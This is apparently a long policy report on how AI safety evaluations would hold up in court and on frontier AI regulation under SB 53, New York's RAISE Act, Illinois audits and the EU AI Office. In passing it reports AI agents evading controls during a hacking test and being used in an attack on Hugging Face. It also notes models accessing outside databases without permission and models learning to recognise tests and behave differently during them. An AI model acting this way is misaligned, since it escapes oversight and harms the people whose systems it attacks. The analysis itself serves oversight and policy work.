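For AI testing, the equivalent of the radio might be someone watching the test as it runs. KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A plaintiff could argue from this that the precaution was known and available. OpenAI could reply that monitoring so many agents was costly or would not have stopped the attack, and a court would have to weigh those answers against the danger. Hand later expressed this comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll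 Towing* (1947), under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Courts treat doctors differently in malpractice cases, where a doctor who follows accepted medical practice has usually met the standard of care. AI developers have a much weaker claim to set their own standard. Licensing boards and a large body of published research constrain medical custom, while the developers are a handful of competing companies that each write their own framework.

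### The rules on experts

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts. The party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on enough facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The judge decides this before a jury hears the opinion.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about a morning-sickness drug and birth defects, the Supreme Court suggested factors for judging a method:

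- whether someone can test it, and has;
- whether other scientists have reviewed it;
- how often it gives wrong answers;
- whether standards control how people carry it out;
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

The list is flexible, so a method can fail on one point and still be admissible. The Court added in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too large. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), it extended the judge's duty to engineers and other technical experts, which would include people who test AI models.

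Bonta's case is in a state court, so California's rules apply. Under *People v. Kelly* (1976), a party relying on a new scientific technique must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts it, that the witness is properly qualified, and that the testers followed correct procedures. That case concerned voiceprints used to identify an anonymous caller. The main witness was a police officer who had built his career on the technique, and the court doubted that he could assess opposing views impartially. A laboratory employee who designed a safety test and then testified that it was reliable would face the same doubt.

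*Kelly* mainly covers techniques that jurors might mistake for infallible, but *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) applies more widely. It requires judges to exclude expert opinions that are speculative or that don't follow from the material they rely on. In that case, a small dental implant company's highest estimate of its lost profits exceeded $1 billion because its expert assumed it would have grown like the industry's leading firms. The California Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony because, even if his arithmetic was right, he had no good reason to compare the company with those firms. An expert who reasons from a simulated network to a real power grid must likewise justify the comparison.

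Federal rule-makers have also considered machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. Their proposed Rule 707 would have held such evidence to Rule 702's requirements if a human witness giving the same opinion would have had to meet them. It could have covered a table of safety scores assigned by an AI model, if the developer offered the table without calling anyone to explain it. At present, a party offering machine-generated evidence usually needs to show only that it is relevant and authentic, according to the National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026).

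The proposal has stalled. It drew more than 70 written comments, and the federal advisory committee on evidence declined to advance it on 7 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026). In June, the committee's parent body sent it back for revision and further study, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Critics had complained that it might also cover routine evidence such as location data, and that poorer litigants could not afford the experts it would require. Officials are moving towards shelving it, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

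### How one published result would fare

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities. The model rediscovered 89.6 percent of them, beating Claude Opus 5.5 by about eight percentage points. Suppose criminals used Mythos 5.2 to break into a hospital's network, the hospital sued Anthropic in federal court, and the hospital's expert cited this result to show what the model could do.

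The method is testable because another team could give the same model the same software and repeat the count. That team would need Anthropic's cooperation, however, because access to Mythos 5.2 is restricted. If only Anthropic's staff had checked the work, the lack of independent peer review would weigh against it, although judges don't exclude evidence for that reason alone.

The main concerns about the error rate are the model's training data and false alarms, not sampling error. With 1,829 vulnerabilities, the sampling error is only about 1.4 percentage points either way, and the lead over Opus 5.5 is far too large to be luck. But because these flaws were public, the model might have read about some of them during training, and the expert would have to explain how the testers ruled that out or allowed for it. The share of flaws rediscovered also does not measure false alarms, so a model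 that flagged every line of code as dangerous would score 100 percent.

No official standard fixes the tools, instructions or computing budget for such a test, so the expert would have to defend Anthropic's choices. Whether the method is generally accepted depends on the claim it is used to support. Testing a model on known software flaws is a familiar method, but researchers have not agreed on how to convert the score into a chance of breaking into a real network.

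A judge would probably let the expert testify that Mythos 5.2 was very good at finding flaws like those in the test, and better at it than Opus 5.5. The benchmark also makes it more plausible that Mythos 5.2 found the flaw in the hospital's network, but records of the attack itself would be much better evidence. Without them, the judge might exclude an opinion that it did, under *Joiner*, because the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great.

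The hospital's lawyers could avoid part of this argument by offering the score as Anthropic's own statement, but they would still need an expert to connect the score to the attack. Anthropic would have a harder task proving that one of its models could not have helped. Ten failed attempts leave open a success rate of up to 26 percent, so an expert who called them proof of inability would risk having the judge exclude the opinion.

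### Would laboratories test less, or write less?

If every bad result can be used as evidence in court, a developer's lawyers may advise it not to look for bad results, or at least not to write them down. They could cite the suit against OpenAI, because the company's disclosures supplied some of the state's best material. But silence is also risky, because the state treats OpenAI's missing answers as part of the misconduct. In August, 15 state attorneys general had also told the company to preserve everything related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Deleting records after such a warning could bring separate penalties.

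The risk that companies will test less is the easier problem to solve. Negligence law already covers what a developer should have known, so ignorance protects a company only if a careful company would also have been ignorant. Under the more precise rule on foreseeable dangers in SB 1047's early drafts, a company that skipped a test its competitors ran would still have been responsible for the dangers those competitors found.

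Preventing companies from writing less is harder, because nobody can easily prove that a document should have existed. Companies can also run their investigations through lawyers in the hope of keeping them secret, but this doesn't always work. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on a data breach that its lawyers had commissioned from a consultant, because the bank would have ordered a similar report anyway for business reasons. A developer might respond to that case by asking its consultants to report by phone instead, which would leave its engineers without written findings to consult when they tried to fix the problem.

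The law already protects some efforts to learn from mistakes. Federal and California rules stop a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove negligence, so OpenAI's new safeguards should not be usable as proof that it was negligent. But many courts do not extend that protection to a company's report on what went wrong.

Aviation goes further. Pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a program run by NASA, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. Federal law bars parties in damages suits from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, though they can still prove the facts by other means. Legislators could adapt both ideas for AI. If a developer reported a failed test promptly and completely, plaintiffs could not use the report itself to prove carelessness, but they could still use the underlying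 logs and question the engineers. A developer that hid or distorted results would lose the protection.

Some proposals offer a broader safe harbor, under which courts would presume that a developer took reasonable care if it passed an approved assessment. This would encourage testing, but it would also let a company that knew better use an outdated assessment as an excuse, much like the one Hand rejected. The presumption would do less damage if plaintiffs could rebut it and if it expired after a year or when the developer changed the model substantially. It should also never cover a danger the developer had found.

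Confidential filing is a more modest remedy. Developers would give a regulator the full results and publish a summary without dangerous details or trade secrets. The regulator could then compare companies and notice if one suddenly reported far fewer problems. But injured people might never learn what the regulator knew, so a court would need the power to let their experts see the file under a secrecy order.

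### What would make an assessment good enough for court

A compliance filing needs little more than complete records, but an assessment should meet five requirements if the developer wants it to survive a challenge from a well-paid opposing expert.

1. *A plan fixed beforehand.* Before the first run, the developer would lodge a dated plan with an outsider. The plan would name the capability in question, the tasks, the number of attempts, the pass mark, the elicitation budget and the treatment of cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the last item alone changed METR's estimate from 11 hours to more than 270. Judges also tend to trust research more if the researchers did it before anyone sued, which is an advantage of routine testing that developers could lose by altering the rules afterwards.

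2. *Full reporting.* The developer would report every run, including the ones it discarded and its reasons for discarding them. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 10 percent of the time. Ten attempts will all fail about 35 percent of the time. If the developer runs three such series and publishes only the best-looking one, it has a 72 percent chance of being able to show ten clean failures.

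3. *Stated error rates.* A confidence interval is necessary, but a court also needs to know how often the whole procedure reaches the wrong verdict. Testers could measure this by examining models that someone else already knows to be dangerous or harmless, including some that their makers have trained to hide an ability. If the testers missed 2 of 20 dangerous models, their observed miss rate would be 10 percent, although the true rate could plausibly be as high as 28 percent. Few developers could state a figure like this today, and it is the one that *Daubert* most directly asks for.

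4. *A recorded model version.* Lawsuits can take years, and by then the product name may refer to a different model. The developer would keep the exact weights and a digital fingerprint of them, along with the instructions, tools and safety filters used in the test. SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra changed when OpenAI supplied a new version, so a report that gave only the product's name could have described either one.

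5. *Replication.* A team that the developer does not control would repeat the test, first with the same tasks to catch mistakes and then with new ones to see whether the result holds more widely. Repeating everything would cost too much, so the outside team should concentrate on whichever results decided how the developer secured or released the model. It should also have the right to publish a different answer. If the developer refused such access before release, a court could still order it to let the other side's experts test the stored version, but by then the harm would usually have happened.

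## Who does the Division's work under the laws now in force?

No single American body does the Division's work. California has divided part of it among the Office of Emergency Services, the Department of Technology and the Attorney General, and has left the rest unassigned. New York has put an office for frontier models inside its financial regulator, and Illinois will rely on independent auditors from 2028. The European Union's AI Office has the widest powers, including the power to restrict a model or take it off the market, which the Division would never have had.

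The laws also differ in who writes the safety standard. In the American states, developers mostly write their own and the state holds them to it. The EU has rules on how developers must test, but it also lets them decide which results are acceptable.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect in January 2026. He described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

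The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any fine-tuning by the developer. Unlike SB 1047, it has no cost test. It protects small companies by reserving the heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", defined as those with revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. But a company can release a leading model before its revenue reaches that threshold. A startup that earned $450 million in 2026 would not count as large at any time in 2027, even if it released the world's most capable model that January.

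A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. This wording requires very little. A company that used no outside assessors, for example, could probably comply by saying so. *What is California's AI safety law*, from the think tank Brookings, lists independent assessments among the things a framework must include, but the statute only requires the developer to describe its approach to them.

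The company can also change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Suppose a framework promises an outside test before the release of any model with a high biology rating, and the company runs out of time for the test. It could delete the promise on 1 June, release the model on 2 June and publish the change by 1 July. The law bans misleading statements, so the company could not claim in the meantime that it had kept the promise, but the text does not clearly forbid the change itself.

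Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a model must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. Unlike SB 1047's final text, SB 53 does not require records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and the languages the model supports.

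Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company chooses another "reasonable schedule". They matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before the public sees it.

### Incidents and penalties

All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which might be the police instead. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

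- death or injury after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident;
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

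This list helps explain why, as KQED reported, OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack on Hugging Face. The first three kinds require physical injury or damage on an enormous scale. The fourth comes closer, because the models evaded controls during a test of hacking, not of deception. But OpenAI could argue that the models had not deceived the company, or that the attack did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to make that judgment, and it has an incentive to decide against reporting.

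The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives from developers. The statute does not give it power to demand further information, inspect a laboratory or test a model.

Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. Unlike the main penalty in SB 1047's final text, they don't require any harm or imminent threat, so a company can owe a penalty for breaking its own framework. But a company that would lose $250 million by delaying a release has little financial reason to fear a $1 million penalty.

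The penalty clause also applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law but owe no penalty under it. The Attorney General might still sue the developer under the Unfair Competition Law.

Under SB 53, changes to the law's definitions are left to the Legislature. The Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would cover it, and whether outsiders could verify that. Michelle Lopes Maldonado writes in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that a broad definition burdens harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones.

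An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update definitions by regulation. Under the final version, if the Department recommends a change in January 2027 and the Legislature passes it that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, the computing power used to train leading models would have roughly quadrupled if it grew at the rate Andreessen Horowitz cited in 2024.

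### What the first year showed

SB 53 follows an approach called "trust but verify", which Newsom's working group set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, examines how California should carry out this approach. It explains that under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

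Singer and colleagues found that once-hypothetical risks became "serious, documented concerns" in the year after SB 53 passed. Models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. The researchers consider SB 53 a critical first step, but want California to improve its capacity to evaluate models, ensure developers report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

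They also treat some basic questions as undecided, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The law had been in force for ten months by then. A company writing its framework in 2026 therefore knew which subjects to cover but not how much detail would satisfy the state.

It is hard to judge from public records how well incident reporting has worked. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its yearly summaries until 2027, and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. If the first summary lists few incidents, it could be because few happened or because the definition of an incident excluded most of those that did.

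A state regulator may be hard to staff because it hires from the same small pool of people as the companies it oversees, and the companies can usually pay more. Since working on the Carnegie report, for example, one member of the writing group has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group OpenAI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance with SB 53 and must depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's own view that the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance and found only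 partial or vague alignment.

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex supports ARI's prediction, because it came from a private group and not from the state. Outsiders can judge only a company's clearly published promises and visible conduct. They could not check, for example, whether a company put as much effort into elicitation as it claimed.

Employees can see more. SB 53 forbids retaliation against those who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer without that responsibility who discovered a falsified test result would have to rely on California's ordinary whistleblower law.

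Defenders reply that the state needed evidence before it could write better rules. In an October article, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53 as a flexible framework whose requirements companies can fill in as best practices develop. John Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also prefers SB 53 to SB 1047, but says its value will depend on execution.

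This is a good argument against writing detailed tests into law in 2025, because several well-known benchmarks failed so quickly. It is a weaker argument against checking what companies report, because a law meant to gather evidence needs that evidence to be complete and accurate. The incident definition is therefore seriously flawed, since it left out the attack on Hugging Face, one of the most informative events of 2026 for anyone writing safety rules.

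### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter than the final act and would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended act dropped the ban and followed SB 53 much more closely. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

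The main addition is a permanent office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must register by filing a statement about their identity and ownership, renew it every two years, and pay assessments that fund the office. The office can make rules to carry out the act and must report on its work each year.

This office is the nearest American equivalent to the Division. Its funding should be steadier, because the Division could have spent its fees only after the California Legislature voted to allow it. The department has relevant experience because it already requires financial companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours and file a yearly statement on their compliance. But the office will also need people who can judge a test of biological uplift, which is very different from checking a bank's security.

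The California and New York laws establish reporting requirements for catastrophic risks, but the standards come mostly from the developers, at least until New York's office uses its rule-making power to ask for more. *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, is therefore partly right that the laws establish both.

Illinois' SB 315 addresses ARI's complaint more directly. *United States*, a survey of the new state laws by the lawyer Tam, reports that developers will need an annual independent audit of their compliance from 2028. The audits should expose a company that promised a test and never ran it, but they will be less useful if the promise was vague. If a company commits only to "appropriate" biology tests in its framework, an auditor can confirm that tests took place but has no agreed basis for calling them too weak.

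Annual audits are also slow for this industry. If an auditor reviews 2028 in early 2029, a promise the company broke in January 2028 could go unnoticed for a year, and the company may have replaced the model by then. Congress could also interrupt all of this work. A draft federal bill described in Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) would override some state laws on AI development for three years.

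### The European AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which formally holds the powers the Office exercises. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable, so the EU can cover a dangerous model that was cheap to train, which neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 could do. Providers can argue that their model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category.

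*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, finds that governments are converging on the broad outlines of frontier regulation but still disagree about definitions and scope. For example, their compute thresholds differ, so the EU would presume that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but SB 53 would not cover it.

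The EU's duties for these models took effect in August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Providers must test their models with standardized methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Suppose a company tells the AI Office that its new model gives novices no useful help with biological weapons, and the Office doubts it. The Office could proceed in stages:

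1. It requests the test records, stating the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. The company risks a fine if it supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. From the records, the Office might discover that the claim rested on a trial too small to detect a doubling of the odds of success.
2. If the records don't settle the matter, the Office evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the company's ordinary interface or by deeper technical means, including the source code.
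3. If the evaluation produces a serious and substantiated concern, the Office can require the company to reduce the risk. Where necessary, the Commission can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
4. If the company refuses access or disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's courts.

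None of the American state offices can take these steps. California can penalize a developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a poor one. In the EU, providers have a separate legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the AI Office can object that a framework is inadequate even if the provider has followed it.

The Act refers to standardized tests, but researchers have not yet agreed on a standard set. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Its chapter on safety and security requires companies to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation of people. Their testers must elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. Outside evaluators must normally take part too, with exceptions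 such as for a model no riskier than one already shown to be safe.

The Code requires each company to define its own levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, leave a safety margin for error and explain its reasoning in a report to the AI Office. This answers two of the complaints against SB 1047, because the company can learn in advance what kind of evidence it needs and the government does not have to name tests that may soon be obsolete. However, the Code does not set a score that guarantees approval, and two companies with identical results could reach different decisions.

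Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they are meeting their legal duties. Companies that don't sign must show in some other adequate way that they comply. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the Division's advice might acquire legal force without anyone admitting it. The European approach is more open, since companies know how much weight the guidance carries and can use another method.

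The Code also sets more precise deadlines for reporting incidents than the American laws do. A company whose model is involved in an incident has two days to file an initial report for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face would fit the cybersecurity category more easily than anything in SB 53, although OpenAI might dispute whether the rules cover tests of an unreleased research model.

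### The Division's duties today

The table takes the Division's main duties in the June 2024 version of SB 1047 and shows who performs them now.

| The Division's duty | In California | Nearest equivalent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Review yearly certifications and publish a summary | Nobody; SB 53 requires no certification | Independent auditors in Illinois, from 2028 |
| Advise the Attorney General on possible violations | Nobody has this duty, though the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with state agencies | The EU AI Office investigates for itself |
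| Accredit auditors | The state is setting up recognition and registration under SB 813 and AB 1405 | The EU AI Office can appoint experts for its own evaluations |
| Publish anonymized incident reports | Office of Emergency Services, in a combined yearly report from 2027 | The EU AI Office receives incident reports |
| Issue guidance and standards on testing | Nobody | The EU's Code of Practice |
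| Say which AI events would amount to a state of emergency | Nobody | No close equivalent |
| Appoint advisory committees on emergencies and open-source AI | Nobody | A scientific panel advises the EU AI Office |
| Charge fees to pay for its work | Nobody | New York's office |
| Draft jury instructions | Nobody | No close equivalent |
| Update the definition of a covered model | Only the Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The European Commission can change its threshold by regulation |

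Some of the Division's unassigned duties matter little. California can consult experts on open-source models without a statutory committee, and juries have little need for special instructions on SB 53 because it gives injured people no right to sue for damages. But juries may still have to decide ordinary negligence cases about AI, and no California office is responsible for explaining what careful testing looks like.

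That lack of guidance is the largest gap. It weakens the bodies that do have duties, because the Office of Emergency Services has no official standard to compare risk summaries with, and the Attorney General has to find his own experts. A company can be held to a clear promise, but one that promises less can comply more easily. ARI (2026) overstated this problem in August 2026 when it argued that if companies may define safety on their own terms, "there are no standards". The experts who advised Newsom in November 2026 recommended that the state set baseline standards itself, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

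The emergency duty matters more than it did in 2024, because the Office of Emergency Services may receive the first official report of a model out of control. SB 53 does not say what kind of AI event would justify emergency measures. Officials would have to decide that during the event, under emergency laws that legislators wrote mainly for fires, floods and earthquakes.

No American body has a standing duty to examine models before release, and the Division would not have had one either. The federal government now does some of this work informally through a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center vets models only if developers volunteer, and its $15 million budget is too small for systematic work, according to the think tank Third Way's *Check Before Launch*.

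Federal officials have also used powers designed for other purposes. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The government showed that it could act much faster than a state legislature or a court, but other developers still had no published rule on which test results might bring the same order.

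## Should the regulator write tests, approve models or judge safety cases?

Any regulator has to settle who writes the safety test, who judges the result, and whether the developer must wait for that judgment before releasing a model. An agency could set the test and the pass mark, or leave nearly everything to the developer and check afterwards. Other dangerous industries have tried most arrangements in between.

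*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that regulation needs three parts: a process for setting standards, a way for governments to see what developers are doing, and a means of enforcement, which could include requiring a license to release or even train a model. The paper also suggested initial standards, under which developers would assess the risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, base the release decision on the results, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards. Later proposals mostly keep the three parts but disagree about how exact the standards should be and who should apply them.

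### One threshold written three ways

Suppose a company trains a model from January to June 2028, tests it in July and August, and wants to release it in September. The regulator fears that criminals could use such a model to take over company networks. It could write a detailed rule:

> A developer must run the model with its safeguards off, ten times on each of the 30 networks in the official set, allowing 100 million tokens per attempt. If the model takes control of any network by any method, the developer may offer the model's cyber functions only to users whose identity it has checked.

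It could write a principle:

> A developer must not release a model in a way that substantially increases the risk of successful attacks on competently defended organizations.

Or it could ask for a safety case, in which the company's main claim might be:

> Releasing this model with its safeguards on will not enable moderately skilled criminals to take over competently defended networks that were previously beyond them.

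The company would have to support that claim with smaller ones, each backed by its own evidence. It might argue that the test networks are no harder to attack than real ones, that its testers were as good at getting help from the model as criminals would be, that the safeguards block most attempts, and that its staff would notice the remaining attempts in time to cut off the user.

Suppose the model succeeds in 2 of the 300 attempts. Under the rule, the company has to restrict access, with no argument about what two successes mean. Under the principle, the company decides for itself whether a 0.7 percent success rate means a substantial increase in risk, and a court may disagree years later. With a safety case, the agency's experts would ask how the two attacks worked. The agency might accept the release if both exploited an old flaw that competent companies have already repaired, but probably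 not if the model found new flaws.

| Condition | Rule | Principle | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer can tell in advance what is required | Yes, in detail | Only roughly | Partly: it knows the claim, but not how much evidence will persuade the agency |
| A test exists that bears on it | Yes, while the 30 networks still resemble real ones | The developer has to find one | The developer has to find one and defend its link to real attacks |
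| An outsider can check the result | Yes, by repeating the test | Only after settling what "substantially" means | Yes, with enough time, expertise and access |
| The agency can keep the standard current | Only by replacing the networks often | Yes, the wording can last for years | Yes, if each new case has to deal with the latest attacks |
| A court can apply it | Easily | With difficulty, after hearing rival experts | Fairly easily, if it reviews only whether the agency's decision was reasonable |

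A rule that specifies a test is the easiest to follow, check and enforce. But a court can enforce a useless test as easily as a good one, and several well-known AI tests have become useless within a year or two.

### Starting with principles

A regulator can make some requirements more specific than others. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats rules and principles as the ends of a scale and recommends choosing a point on it for each requirement. For example, a deadline for reporting incidents can be exact from the first day, while a duty to test for dangerous capabilities may have to start out vague.

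For frontier AI, they would begin mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers meet them, and move towards rules over time. This advice rests on seven assumptions:

- the risks are poorly understood and change quickly;
- many safety practices are still new;
- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives don't match the public interest;
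- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules;
- developers can handle uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues concede that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules. The events of 2026 support most of the assumptions, but some of them together create a risk. If developers have reasons to cut corners and the regulator knows much less than they do, the regulator may accept poor practices because it can't recognize them. The proposal therefore depends on close oversight and on quickly building the regulator's expertise. SB 53 lets developers set most of their own standards but doesn't provide that oversight.

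With close oversight, the company in the example would show the regulator its test plan in June. The regulator might reply that the 30 networks were too easy, and the company could add harder ones before release. Without close oversight, the company might hear nothing from the regulator until after an attack.

Principles can also stay vague for decades if nobody has the job of replacing them with specific rules. A regulator could avoid this by publishing its judgments. If it tells one company that ten attempts are too few, every other company knows to run more, and enough decisions like that would give the regulator most of the content of a rule.

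### Self-certification, as with cars

Under a 1966 law, American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and they don't need the government's approval to sell a new model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then buys some cars and tests them, and can order a recall if one fails. The standards are detailed. In one frontal crash test, sensors in a dummy's head measure how violently the head moves, and a formula turns the readings into an injury score that may not exceed 700.

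Under this system, an AI company would run the official cyber test in August, certify the result and release the model in September. The agency would repeat the test on the released model and order a correction if the model failed. SB 1047 included the certification but no official test.

Self-certification doesn't delay the company, and the agency spends money only on the models it decides to check. Corrections may be easier than with cars, since many owners never bring a recalled car in for repair, while a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for everyone at once. But nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded. A catastrophe could also happen before the agency checks the model, so self-certification suits dangers that cause harm gradually.

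It also needs a test that produces the same result for everyone who runs it. The 1966 law requires standards to be objective, and in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972) a federal appeals court sent part of a crash-protection standard back to the agency for failing that requirement. The agency had described its test dummy so loosely that two laboratories could follow the instructions, use different dummies and get different results. The scaffold, token limit and prompts can similarly affect the result of a cyber test, so an AI regulator that left them unspecified could have its standard sent back for the same reason.

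When every detail of a test is fixed, a company knows exactly what to prepare for. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test and pollute less during it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring cars on the road. Volkswagen's engineers designed this deception deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. A regulator would therefore need some equivalent of the road measurements, such as records of how the model behaves with real customers.

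The comparison with crash tests fails most seriously when it comes to interpreting the score. Researchers worked out the limits for crash dummies from studies of real injuries, and officials can compare test results with tens of thousands of road deaths a year. There is no record of AI catastrophes to show that a model with 2 successes in 300 is dangerous and a model with none is safe.

### Approval before release, as with drugs

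In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after its laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024) uses this story to introduce a proposal for similar approval of frontier models, though it takes most of the procedure from aircraft certification.

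The company in the example would need permission before it started training in January. It would have to describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's capabilities would develop, and show that the agreed security measures were in place. While training continued under supervision, the company and the regulator would work together on two documents. In the first, called the certification basis, the regulator would list every requirement the model had to meet before release. In the second, the company would plan an experiment for each requirement, such as the 300 attempts for the one on network attacks.

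The company would then run the experiments in July and August, and the regulator would verify them. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a deployment card setting out the conditions of release and the company's continuing duties. The card might allow a general release but limit the cyber functions to approved users.

Writing the plan jointly lets the two sides agree on the pass mark before either knows the result. Drug companies can similarly agree on a trial's design with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they enroll patients.

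*Certified Safe* acknowledges that a company might use an unapproved model internally, that the compute threshold might cover harmless models, and that the paperwork might slow American developers down. More fundamentally, nobody has yet written a complete list of requirements for a safe release or designed reliable experiments to test them all. The paper calls for agencies and researchers to start on both urgently. Until they succeed, the certification basis would be largely guesswork.

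The FDA can measure much of what it cares about, because drug trials compare deaths, recoveries and side effects between people who take a drug and people who don't. Nobody can count AI catastrophes that way, and the nearest AI equivalent, the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, measured success at harmless tasks. A drug also keeps the same chemistry after approval, but users can give an approved model new tools or, if they have the weights, train it further.

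Time is another difference. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, after two months of initial checks. At the pace AISI calculated from METR's data, the length of the software tasks that leading models can do reliably would grow about fivefold in those ten months. By then the approved model would be far behind the newest ones, and the company would have pressed the agency to hurry or moved its release abroad.

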